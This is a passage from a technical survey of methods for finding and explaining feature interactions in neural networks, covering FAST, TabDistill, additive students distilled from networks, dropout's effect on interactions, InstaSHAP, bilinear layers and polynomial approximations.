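The AND unit shows why this works. With the four inputs equally likely, the best main effects leave residuals of 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. A cut on $x_1$ alone doesn't help, because the residuals on each side average to zero. Cutting both features puts each input in its own quadrant, which reduces the average squared residual from 1/16 to 0.

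FAST needs only one pass through the data for each pair. It stores running totals, so from the sum of the residuals in one quadrant it can calculate the other three by subtraction. On 10,000 cases from F1, the first of the ten functions in NID's tests, fitting the curves and ranking all pairs took about ten seconds, while Additive Groves took almost a week. FAST put ten of the eleven true pairs at the top of its ranking.

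Lou and colleagues tested the whole model on ten real data sets. Adding pairs to an additive model reduced its error by an average of 16% on the regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, and 19% on the classification tasks. Random forests, which average many unrestricted trees, had average errors 17% and 21% lower than the additive model without pairs. On a two-class version of the letter data, the error rate was 17.8% without interactions, 8.6% with all 120 pairs and 6.2% for a random forest. The pairs therefore achieved about four fifths of the random forest's improvement on the kind of task for which NID reported one 16-way interaction, but few people would read the 120 heat maps needed to show them.

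FAST doesn't use a teacher, so it is a natural baseline for testing whether a teacher is worth the extra work. Its main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. In simulations with 100 features and 1,000 planted interactions, it needed at least a million cases for an average precision above 0.7. A teacher pretrained on other tabular data might do better on small data sets.

### TabDistill

Jia and colleagues tested this idea in April 2026 with a method called TabDistill. Its teacher is TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. To make a prediction for a row in a new table, TabPFN takes that row and the table's labelled rows as input, so fitting it to a data set does not change its weights.

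TabDistill runs SPEX on each row of the data, with interactions of up to three features and 500 masked outputs per row. It counts how many rows each interaction appears in and passes the most frequent ones to an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns their shapes from the labels.

The researchers used 35 regression and 44 classification data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. They compared nine ways to select between one and eight interactions: FAST, RuleFit, and TabDistill with seven indices. They ranked the nine resulting models for every data set and number of interactions. The table shows each selector's average rank (lower is better) by absolute error on the regression tasks and by F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on the classification tasks.

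| Selector | Rank by absolute error | Rank by F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| TabDistill, Faith-Banzhaf (standard version) | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| TabDistill, Shapley-Taylor | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| TabDistill, Faith-Shap | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| TabDistill, dividends | 3.71 | 3.06 |
| TabDistill, Shapley interaction index | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| TabDistill, Banzhaf interaction index | 4.28 | 3.05 |
| TabDistill, Fourier coefficients | 4.61 | 3.41 |
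| FAST | 4.64 | 3.81 |
| RuleFit | 5.16 | 4.31 |

All seven versions of TabDistill rank above FAST on both measures, although the version using Fourier coefficients is barely ahead on absolute error. Jia and colleagues recommend Faith-Banzhaf, but Shapley-Taylor does slightly better on F1, and the four best indices are too close for the choice to matter much. A set's Banzhaf interaction index is its Fourier coefficient multiplied by −2 once for each feature in the set. The two measures therefore put sets of the same size in the same order of strength, and differ only in how much they favour larger sets.

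The standard version's advantage is largest when the model can include only one interaction, where it has a rank of 1.82 on absolute error against 3.56 for FAST. With eight interactions, the ranks are 4.23 and 4.91. On classification AUC, FAST is slightly ahead at five and six interactions.

Average ranks don't show how large the improvements are. They may also exaggerate FAST's disadvantage, because seven of the nine selectors are versions of the same method. Without ties, the nine average ranks would have a mean of 5, but for absolute error the mean is about 4.1, so ties must be common. If several versions choose the same interactions and narrowly beat FAST, FAST can fall several places because of that one result.

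Jia and colleagues give actual errors for one data set, the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars. With ten interactions each, the mean absolute error was 536.1 for TabDistill, 540.0 for FAST and 545.9 for RuleFit. TabDistill's lead over FAST is less than 1%, on a single split of the data. That lead may come partly from larger terms, which are harder to read. FAST selects only pairs, while TabDistill's ten interactions include four triples and one set of four features. RuleFit's list contains the same triple five times, so only six of its ten interactions are distinct.

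One of TabDistill's larger interactions combines longitude, latitude and whether the car is a sport model. The researchers support it with median prices in four regions, given here in thousands of dollars.

| Model type | North-east | North-west | South-east | South-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sport | 9.80 | 9.39 | 9.30 | 9.40 |
| Sport | 5.50 | 5.70 | 5.80 | 5.90 |

The four-corner difference of longitude and latitude is 9.80 − 9.39 − 9.30 + 9.40 = 0.51 for non-sport cars and −0.10 for sport cars. This gap is consistent with a three-way interaction, but the calculation uses raw medians, so differences in the cars' age or mileage between regions could also produce it.

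Jia and colleagues also checked whether the selected interactions change with the number of samples. With 200 samples, 82% of TabDistill's eight interactions matched those it selected with 500, compared with 55% for FAST. With 100 samples, the match was 60% for TabDistill and 58% for FAST. The paper describes the samples as queries to TabPFN, but FAST makes no such queries, so its samples were presumably rows of data. If so, using fewer samples gave FAST less data to learn from but did not reduce TabPFN's data, so the comparison favours TabDistill.

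The choice of student model seems to matter more than the choice of interactions. In another comparison, on regression data sets, an Explainable Boosting Machine with four interactions from TabDistill had an average rank of 2.26 among six models. PyGAM, another additive model, averaged 4.65 with the same interactions, worse than plain linear regression at 4.33. TabPFN, the teacher, came first at 1.63, so the Explainable Boosting Machine does not generally beat it.

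The researchers explain why TabPFN makes a good teacher by showing that it learns planted interactions and decision trees more accurately than several other models, including an Explainable Boosting Machine. These tests measure TabPFN's predictions, not how well SPEX extracts interactions from it. TabDistill also worked with another pretrained teacher, TabICL, on 42 classification data sets, so it doesn't depend on TabPFN alone.

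It is still unknown whether the method works on larger data sets. With 2,000 rows, 500 masked outputs per row already require a million predictions from the teacher, and Jia and colleagues suggest using ProxySPEX to reduce this computation. SPEX's ability to search among very many interactions is also unnecessary for their data sets. Nine features have only 512 possible masks, 36 pairs and 84 triples, so one could compute the indices exactly.

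### Training a network to be additive

Researchers can train a network that is additive from the start instead of extracting interactions from a finished one. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018), Tsang, Liu and colleagues divided a network into 20 separate blocks and added up their outputs. Each block has a gate for every feature, a number close to 0 or 1 that determines whether the feature can enter the block. A block that admits three features can create an interaction of order 3 at most.

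The network learns the gates during training, along with its weights. If $k_i$ is the number of features that enter block $i$, $B$ the number of blocks, $\tilde B$ the number of blocks in use and $K$ the highest order the user wants, the method adds this penalty to the training error:

$$\max\Big(\max_i k_i - K,\ 0\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{\tilde B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} k_i.$$

The first part of the penalty is positive only when some block has more than $K$ features. The second part encourages small interactions in general, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Once every block is within the limit, the gates stay fixed and training continues without the penalty.

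| Data | Pairs only | Higher order | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (error) | 0.448 | 0.43 (order 4) | 0.445 |
| Bike sharing (error) | 0.31 | 0.240 (order 4) | 0.22 |
| Hospital readmission (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.77 (order 6) | 0.771 |

On housing and hospital readmission, an additive network with only pairwise interactions does almost as well as an ordinary network. Bike sharing needs larger interactions, and even with order 4 the additive network is slightly worse. In distinguishing photographs of cats from those of deer, the additive network matched an ordinary one only when each block could use 20 pixels, which is too many for the model to be readable.

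A network of this kind needs no separate explanation, and its surfaces don't have to be checked against a teacher, because their sum is the model's output. The surfaces may still misrepresent the data. Tsang and colleagues warn that training may settle on the wrong interactions, and several blocks may learn the same one. The approach also can't explain a network that is already trained and in use.

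Unlike NIT, Enouen and Liu's method first takes its interactions from an ordinary network. The two are sometimes grouped together because both produce an additive network as the final model. GAMI-Net, which Enouen and Liu discuss as related work, is closer to NIT. It builds an additive network in three stages and considers a pair of features only if at least one of them has already proved useful.

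### When the student beats its teacher

A student that predicts better than its teacher must compute a different function. The size of the difference has a simple lower bound. If $F$ is the teacher and $\hat F$ the student, then on any set of test cases

$$\sqrt{\text{mean of }(F-\hat F)^2}\ \ge\ \big|\text{RMSE}(F) - \text{RMSE}(\hat F)\big|,$$

where RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. In Enouen and Liu's bike-sharing results, the teacher's mean squared error is 0.374 and that of the student with pairs is 0.127. The square roots are about 0.61 and 0.36, so the typical difference between their outputs is at least 0.25. This is a large difference next to the student's own typical error of 0.36, and the true figure could be much larger. Equal errors wouldn't prove that the two models agree either, since they could be wrong about different cases.

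The bike-sharing teacher predicts hardly better than the student without interactions, whose error is 0.387. The teacher may have been a poor network. The ordinary network in the NIT study had an RMSE of 0.22 on bike-sharing data, or a squared error of about 0.05, although the two studies may have prepared the data differently. Enouen and Liu still used this weak teacher to find the interaction between hour and working day, so the teacher had evidently learned something about the interaction. Adding pairs cut the student's error by two thirds. But the student's surface for these two features shows how rentals depend on them in the data, and reveals little about how the teacher used them.

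If adding an interaction improves the student, that is therefore only weak evidence that the teacher relied on it. FAST finds many helpful interactions without any teacher, and sometimes even random ones help. On Pole, a telecommunications data set, Lou and colleagues reduced the error from 21.6 to 11.4 with 1,000 random pairs and to 10.6 with FAST's top 1,000. Pole has only about 1,100 pairs, so 1,000 random ones include most of the useful ones. On a physics data set with about 3,000 pairs, 1,000 random pairs made almost no difference, while FAST's pairs reduced the error rate from 28.8% to 28.2%. Comparing the teacher's top pairs with a random list of the same length is a useful check on whether the teacher's ranking contributed anything.

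Correlated features weaken the evidence further. If a teacher uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, and $x_6$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$, adding the pair {2,6} can also improve the student. Lou and colleagues found that a false pair's weight shrank quickly during boosting when the true pair was also in the model. This correction does not happen if the true pair is missing from the list.

Refitting also tends to leave out a network's mistakes. If the network has learned an interaction that is absent from new data, adding it to the student will not reduce the validation error.

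The usual reply is that reproducing the teacher doesn't matter, because the goal is often a readable model that predicts well. This is convincing when the student replaces the teacher. If a hospital uses the student to estimate patients' risk, its doctors need to know what the student computes, and they can check that directly from its curves. For example, Enouen and Liu's model of hospital deaths uses a score of how conscious a patient is. The predicted risk falls as patients become more alert, as expected, but rises again at the top two scores. Enouen and Liu think patients just below those scores survive more often because they receive special care. A doctor who saw this curve would know not to assume that the most alert patients are in greater danger than those just below them.

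On this view, the teacher is only a tool for choosing interactions, so it has to choose them better than methods that need less computation. On bike sharing, an Explainable Boosting Machine had an error of 0.124 without a teacher, compared with 0.127 for Enouen and Liu's student with pairs. TabDistill's better ranks are the best evidence here that a teacher can help, at least on small data sets with room for only a few interactions. But this view doesn't apply to a network that will stay in use, because explaining that network requires a student fitted to its outputs instead of the data labels.

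## Training an additive model to copy the network

Copying needs no labels, because the teacher can produce an output for any input. The student can therefore have as many training cases as the available compute allows.

*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) traces the idea to Craven and Shavlik, who turned a small network into a decision tree, and to model compression, in which a large model labels new data so that a smaller model can learn from it. The aim here is a model that a person can read, rather than a faster one as in compression.

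### Copying one order at a time

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs and record the teacher's output for each. For a classifier, this is usually the raw score, because converting it to a probability loses information.
2. Fit a curve for each feature, so that the sum of the curves comes as close as possible to the teacher's outputs.
3. Subtract that sum from the teacher's outputs and fit surfaces for pairs of features to the residuals.
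4. Subtract again and fit terms for triples.

At each stage, the reconstruction score rises by the share of the output variance that terms of that order account for. For example, suppose the teacher computes the AND of three inputs, with all eight combinations of 0 and 1 equally likely. The output variance is 7/64. The main effects account for 3/64, the pairs for another 3/64 and the triple for the last 1/64, so the score goes from 0.43 to 0.86 to 1.

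Only a seventh of the variance counts as third-order, although the network computes nothing except a three-way AND, because each stage accounts for all the variance its terms can reproduce. The shares therefore measure how much is lost by stopping at a given order, not how the network builds its output. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) similarly says that copies in general give little insight into a network's internal representation of the data.

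The shares also depend on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose the network computes $x_1x_2$, and both inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the main effects reproduce none of the variance and the pair accounts for all of it. If their correlation is 0.5, the main effects reproduce 64% of the variance, even though the network is the same.

### Boosted trees and dropout

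Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, used boosted trees for this procedure. They fitted trees of depth 1 to the network's outputs, trees of depth 2 to the residuals, and trees of depth 3 to what remained. A tree of depth 1 splits on one feature, so a sum of such trees is a sum of single-feature curves. Trees of depth 2 can combine two features along a branch, and trees of depth 3 can combine three.

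The method was tested on networks trained to output a single feature or the product of two or three features, chosen from five independent features between −1 and 1. A perfect copy would assign all the variance to effects involving that number of features. With only 100 inputs, the shallow trees failed to learn everything they could represent. The deeper trees, which can also represent main effects, learned the rest, so the method overestimated high-order effects. The shares became more accurate with 1,000 inputs and again with 10,000, and the method never overestimated low-order effects. Overestimating high-order effects is usually easy to avoid, because the teacher can label 10,000 inputs almost as easily as 100.

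Lengerich and his co-authors used the method to study dropout, which switches off inputs or hidden units at random during training. If dropout switches off each input with probability $p$, an interaction of $k$ features survives with probability $(1-p)^k$, because all $k$ inputs must stay on. At $p = 0.5$, a main effect survives half the time, a pair a quarter of the time and a triple an eighth of the time, so the network learns larger interactions more slowly.

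According to the paper, this balances the growing number of possible interactions, but it does so only roughly. With 25 features, there are 25 main effects and 2,300 triples. Multiplying these counts by their survival rates at $p = 0.5$ gives 12.5 and 287.5.

The researchers then trained networks on 1,500 cases of pure noise with 25 features, so anything the networks learned was spurious. More dropout reduced the total size of the effects in the copies, especially the high-order effects. The comparison between dropout rates seems more reliable than the exact shares, because the check on planted products used only five features.

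Dropout also removes real interactions. Lengerich and colleagues added a class to a newsgroup dataset and made it the correct label only when $k$ extra features all exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell as $k$ grew, from 0.375 with one extra feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On bike-sharing data from New York, where real interactions matter, the best rate was zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had only a modest effect on interactions before it made training unstable.

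These results also affect how to interpret the credible intervals of Cui and colleagues, who leave dropout on after training to measure uncertainty. Lengerich and his co-authors tested networks that had learned products of one to four features and predicted all of them confidently. With dropout left on, the predictions for the product of four became very uncertain, while those for a single feature barely changed. An interval obtained this way may be wide partly because the interaction involves many features, rather than because the data leave the interaction uncertain.

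### Copies of five networks

The dropout study used only the size of the error at each stage and explicitly did not offer its trees as general explanations, but Tan and colleagues wanted people to read the student's curves. They copied networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on five data sets: bike rentals, loan risk scores, particle readings from a telescope (Magic), pneumonia deaths and credit applications (FICO).

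The distances in the table are root mean squared differences between an explanation's outputs and the network's. The last column gives the best of three alternatives, which build curves from partial dependence, averaged Shapley values or averaged gradients. Accuracy is measured against the labels, as error for the first two data sets and as AUC for the others.

| Data | Network's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's distance from network | Best alternative's distance |
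|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Loan scores (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 3.85 |
| Magic (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 | 2.15 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| FICO (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The copy is closest to the network on every data set, as expected, because only it was fitted to minimise this distance. On bike rentals its advantage is tiny, and all the explanations are far from the network because none of them includes interactions.

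On pneumonia, the copy predicts deaths as well as the network does, but their predictions for individual patients still differ. The distance of 0.35 in log-odds is enough to move a predicted risk of 10% to about 14% or 7%.

Adding feature pairs reduced the copy's error against the labels from 0.98 to 0.60 on bike rentals and from 2.35 to 2.13 on loan scores, but made almost no difference on the other three datasets. On Magic, a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.908 for the copy with pairs. This suggests the network may use interactions of more than two features on that dataset.

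Tan and colleagues also tested whether the curves respond to known changes in a network. They added 1 to the bike rentals wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and copied it again. The new humidity curve had a bump in that range. But when they doubled rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, bumps appeared in the curves for both temperature and "feeling temperature", two features with a correlation of 0.988. The experiment doesn't settle whether the network used both features or the copy divided one effect between them.

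Researchers used the copy to audit the network trained on the credit data. The data's publisher had encouraged modellers to make predictions rise or fall steadily with 16 of the features. In the copy, 15 of those curves went in the recommended direction, but the curve for months since the most recent account opened rose when it should have fallen. The researchers then tested the network directly by varying this feature in every case while keeping the other features fixed. The network's output rose in 70% of cases.

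### Can people use the curves?

Tan, Hooker and colleagues added a user study when they revised this work as *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2023). They recruited 50 people who knew some machine learning and gave each person one explanation of the bike-rental network. The table compares a copy made of five curves with a depth-4 decision tree that uses the same five features. About a dozen people saw each of these explanations.

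| Task | Five curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Described the morning and evening peaks | 75% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The curves were better for seeing patterns but not for calculating. In another comparison with only two features, everyone given a small tree calculated the temperature effect correctly, compared with 14% of those given two curves.

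The study measured how well people understood the copy, which can differ from how well they understood the network. The network had learned that rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on weekends, but a single curve for the hour averages over both kinds of day. People who described two daily peaks read the curve correctly but misdescribed the network's behavior on weekends. A surface for hour and working day would correct this, though the study did not test whether people can read one.

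### What a high reconstruction score can hide

A reconstruction score averages over all inputs, so it can miss a large error on a few of them. Suppose a teacher is an additive part with a variance of 1 plus a rule that adds 2 to the output for one input in a hundred, regardless of the additive part. A student that reproduces the additive part and misses the rule has a mean squared error of 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. The teacher's variance is about 1.04, so the student scores

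$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.04}{1.04} \approx 0.96.$$

A student with no missing rule and an error of 0.2 on every input gets the same score as the student with the missing rule. It would be fine for most purposes, but an auditor who studied the student with the missing rule could overlook what they were looking for, such as a rule that raises the price of a loan for one small group.

A user who builds the student in stages might also miss the rule. If the rule applies when two independent features are both present, and each is present in a tenth of cases, adding the correct pair raises the score by only about 0.03, so a user who stops when the gains become small could easily leave the pair out.

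Reporting the largest error as well as the average helps, since the largest error here is 2. However, the test set has to include inputs that the rule affects. If a rule affects one input in a hundred, there is a 5% chance that 300 random cases will include none of those inputs. For a rule that affects one input in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 cases to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%. The largest error can also come from a single odd input that has no practical importance.

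Subgroup scores are more informative when the groups are defined by the features in the rule. For the student that misses the two-feature rule, the score is 0.96 overall, 0.71 among cases with the first feature, and −3 among cases with both features. A negative score means predicting the group's average would have been more accurate. Grouping by an unrelated feature would give 0.96 in every group, which would hide the missed rule.

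When nobody knows which groups to check, the residuals are a better place to start. In this example they are 0 for 99% of the inputs and 2 for the rest, and a small decision tree fitted to them would find the two features. In practice, the copy's other errors obscure this pattern. If those errors are also around 2, the rule may be impossible to see.

An auditor who suspects a particular rule can test for it directly by constructing inputs where it would apply and matching inputs where it wouldn't, then running both through the network.

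The choice of measure also affects how accurate an explanation appears. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, on a small network for the Magic data, 16 extreme gradients gave the averaged-gradient explanation a distance of 35.4 from the network, compared with 1.1 for the copy. Yet its AUC was 0.845, higher than the 0.810 the same method achieved for the larger network, where its distance was only 2.9. AUC depends on the order of the predictions, so a few extreme values hardly affect it. Squared error reveals errors of that size but not a moderate one like the rule above.

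### Which inputs to copy on

A student can match its teacher perfectly on one set of inputs and fail on another. Suppose the teacher is the AND unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and its inputs in the real data are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1. A student trained on these data learns $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. If it is trained instead on the four combinations of 0 and 1, as masking with a baseline of zero would produce, it learns $x_1x_2$.

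| Student | Score on real data | Score on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 1 | −0.33 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.83 | 1 |

Each student matches the network exactly on the inputs it was fitted to. Only the second student has an interaction, and the network has none on the real data.

The student is usually trained on the network's outputs for the original training data, with the labels discarded. These data reflect the cases the network was built for, but they may contain few examples of a rare rule. When two features nearly always move together, the data also do not determine how the student should divide an effect between them. New unlabelled data from where the network is used avoid the shortage of rare examples if there are enough of them. They are also better if conditions have changed since training, because the copy should describe how the network treats current cases.

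Synthetic points can cover combinations that the data lack, and any number of them can be generated. But the student must then also fit the network's behaviour on unrealistic cases, such as a four-year-old parent, which may make it fit realistic ones less well. A network could also be built to behave well on artificial inputs and badly on real ones. Tan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues built biased models that produced innocent-looking explanations.

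The student can also be trained only on inputs near a single case. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) distinguishes such local students, of which LIME is the best known, from global ones fitted to all the training data. A local student that is accurate for one patient may be wrong for another, so it can't replace a global copy in an audit of the whole network.

It seems sensible to fit the student on realistic inputs and report separate scores for held-out real cases, rare combinations and masked inputs. If the student scores much worse on one of these sets, its curves describe the network poorly there.

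### InstaSHAP

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, train an additive student on masked outputs, so that it also provides Shapley values. For each training input $x$, the method draws a random set $S$ of features to keep, using the same weights as Faith-Shap. The student drops every term that involves a masked feature, and the remaining terms have to predict the masked output $v_x(S)$:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_S \Big(v_x(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} \phi_T(x_T)\Big)^2.$$

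Faith-Shap solves a new problem of this kind for each input. In InstaSHAP, each $\phi_T$ is one curve or surface that applies to all inputs, so the result is a global model. After training, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve plus half of each pair term and a third of each triple term that contains that feature. An earlier method, FastSHAP, also learns to output Shapley values, but each of its scores can depend on every feature, so it can't be plotted as a curve. On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP's Shapley values were more accurate than FastSHAP's.

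The masking also prevents the student's pair terms from absorbing main effects, because a feature's main effect has to predict the output when the other feature in the pair is missing.

Enouen and Liu propose a check on Shapley values. If an additive model without interactions can match a network's accuracy or predictions, the Shapley values for that data set are generally trustworthy; otherwise, they probably obscure important interactions. On bike rentals, such a model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a network and 6.2% for an additive model with a few interactions. The differences were much larger on photographs of 200 bird species.

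| Model | Correct species |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 65.0% |
| Additive over single patches | 33.2% |
| Additive over blocks of 2 × 2 patches | 45.8% |
| Additive over blocks of 3 × 3 patches | 46.8% |

After the first increase in block size, further increases barely help. Enouen and Liu conclude that the ordinary network needs interactions between distant patches or among a larger number of patches, although a better additive design might narrow the gap.

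These figures measure performance on the task, not agreement with a particular network. Matching accuracy is the weaker half of the proposed check. The pneumonia copy, for example, had the same AUC as its teacher but predicted different risks. Comparing the copy's predictions with the network's is a better test of whether Shapley values suit that network.

InstaSHAP's masking can also mislead an auditor, because it uses matching draws, which let correlations in the data affect what the student learns. In the earlier example, the network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. Keeping either feature alone gives the same masked output as keeping both, so a student with pair terms learns a main effect of $x_1$, an equal main effect of $x_2$, and a pair term of $-x_1$ that removes the double counting.

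Enouen and Liu call this a redundant interaction and find one between altitude and soil type in data on forest cover. It is useful information about the data, since either feature can replace the other. But it misdescribes the network in the example, which neither uses $x_2$ nor contains an interaction.

### Copying the network's mistakes

Tan and colleagues show most directly how copying a network differs from fitting a new model to the labels. They used a function of ten features that has no interactions. An additive model fitted to the labels had an error of 0.02. The large network had an error of 0.14, and its additive copy had an error of 0.12. Both additive models used the same kind of curves, so the copy's extra error must come from the network. A smaller network and its copy both had an error of 0.46.

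The refitted model predicts the function better, but it would look the same whichever network was in use. The copy's curves gave some indication of where the network would fail. Tan and colleagues chose inputs where the large network's copied curves departed from the true ones, and the network's error there was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. On inputs where the small network's curves were right, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall (the small network's overall error was slightly higher in this earlier version of the experiment). Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

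A copy can reproduce only the mistakes that its terms can express. The large network's squared error was about 0.020, and its copy's was about 0.014. Tan and colleagues note that a network mixes all its features in every layer and tends to learn combinations that the function doesn't contain. A sum of single-feature curves can't represent those combinations. An auditor looking for wrongly learned interactions therefore has to add pairwise terms to the copy, or examine the part of the network's output that the curves don't fit, even when the curves alone predict the labels better than the network does.

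## Turning the network into polynomials and formulas

Readers have to study an additive student's curves and surfaces one plot at a time. An equation is more compact, and readers can use algebra to work out what it does for any input, even outside the plotted range. Researchers can rewrite some networks exactly as polynomials, approximate ordinary networks with polynomials, or search for a formula that matches a network or one of its parts.

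### Exact polynomials from bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study networks whose only nonlinearity is multiplication. Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. If the two sets of weights are $w$ and $v$, the unit's output is

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_j x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j.$$

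The numbers $w_iv_j$ form a table called the interaction matrix, with a row and a column for each input. Since $x_ix_j$ and $x_jx_i$ are the same product, only the total of entries $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ matters, so both can be replaced by their average:

$$b_{ij} = \tfrac12\,(w_iv_j + w_jv_i).$$

This averaging can reveal that two inputs don't interact. The unit $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ has weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which give

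$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries cancel and leave $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Every weight is nonzero, yet the output is a sum of two main effects. A score based on absolute weights, like NID's, would be the same for this unit and for $(x_1+x_2)(x_1+x_2)$, which contains the interaction $2x_1x_2$.

The layer's output is a weighted sum of its units' outputs, so its interaction matrix is the same weighted sum of their matrices. The layer's matrix therefore also reflects any cancellation between units. If the inputs can vary freely, two inputs interact in the layer exactly when their averaged entry in this matrix is nonzero.

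For an image with hundreds of pixels, the matrix is too large to read. Pearce and colleagues therefore split it into eigenvectors, perpendicular directions $u_k$ with strengths $\lambda_k$, so that the output becomes

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(u_k \cdot x)^2.$$

For example, the product $x_1x_2$ becomes $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. The two squared terms add up, but each one mixes both inputs. An eigenvector for an image can mix every pixel, so it helps a reader only if it forms a recognisable pattern.

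On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, many eigenvectors responded to recognisable parts of a digit. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In networks trained without measures against overfitting, the eigenvectors emphasised stray pixels near the edge of the image.

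Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a known rule, under which an image counts as "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. One eigenvector was much stronger than the rest, and it matched the picture. The rule suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative. They also had to train their own bilinear network for this test, because the method does not work on the network the puzzle was designed for.

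In a small language model with bilinear layers, researchers found an interaction like the one in "not good". They first used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a layer's activity with a few active features at a time. One output feature is active at words such as "not" and makes "good" more likely to come next. It needs both a negation feature and a feature that would otherwise promote words such as "bad", much like a logical AND. The output feature's full interaction matrix is exact, but a version short enough to read is an approximation. Two of the matrix's eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, which accounts for less than half of the variance, and the researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

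Stacking layers also makes the polynomial much larger. Two bilinear layers give degree 4 and six give degree 64, even without attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) adds a form of attention that is a polynomial of degree 5, so a whole transformer can be treated as one polynomial and stored in compressed form. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a network's internal activity with polynomial features whose geometry follows from the weights. The field is still young. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works on interpretability.

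The main limitation is that the network must be trained with bilinear layers from the start. This seems to reduce performance only slightly. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, bilinear language models matched standard ones given equal training time and did slightly worse given equal data.

### Polynomial fits to ordinary networks

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives polynomial approximations of networks that already use ReLU or similar functions. Like copying, the method minimises the squared difference from the network's outputs, but it calculates the best fit from the weights instead of from a sample of inputs.

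To do this, they assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. Each hidden unit's weighted sum $y$ is then normally distributed too, and standard formulas give the unit's average output and its covariance with every input. For a ReLU unit,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{ReLU}(y),\,x_j) = P(y>0)\;\mathrm{Cov}(y,\,x_j).$$

This is the covariance the unit would have without the ReLU, multiplied by the chance that the unit is on. Summing these results over the units, weighted by their output weights, gives everything needed for the best linear fit. For a quadratic fit, the method treats each product $x_ix_j$ as an extra input and solves the same kind of problem.

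Higher-degree polynomials fit a single ReLU unit more closely. If the unit's input $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic fit is about $0.2 + 0.5y + 0.2y^2$.

| Degree of polynomial | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.99 |

If $y = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, with independent inputs, the quadratic contains the term $0.2x_1x_2$, so the interaction has an explicit coefficient.

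However, the fit can fail badly outside the assumed distribution. At $y=-5$, the ReLU outputs 0 and the quadratic about 2.7. At $y=10$, the ReLU outputs 10 and the quadratic about 25. Such inputs are so rare under the assumed distribution that they barely affect the score. The coefficients also depend on this distribution. If the mean of $y$ is 3 instead of 0, the unit is nearly always on, and the coefficient of $y^2$ falls from 0.2 to about 0.002.

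Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, even at the end of training. A linear fit also did well early in training, but it worsened sharply, starting between steps 500 and 1,000 and continuing until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the network first learned mostly linear patterns and then quadratic ones.

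They measured these fits on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, one for each digit, rather than on the images themselves. The quadratic fit was only partly in closed form. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products of pixels, too many to solve for exactly under this mixture, so they started from a simpler exact solution and finished by gradient descent. Higher-degree fits are computationally infeasible for large layers, so there is little else to try if the quadratic fits poorly.

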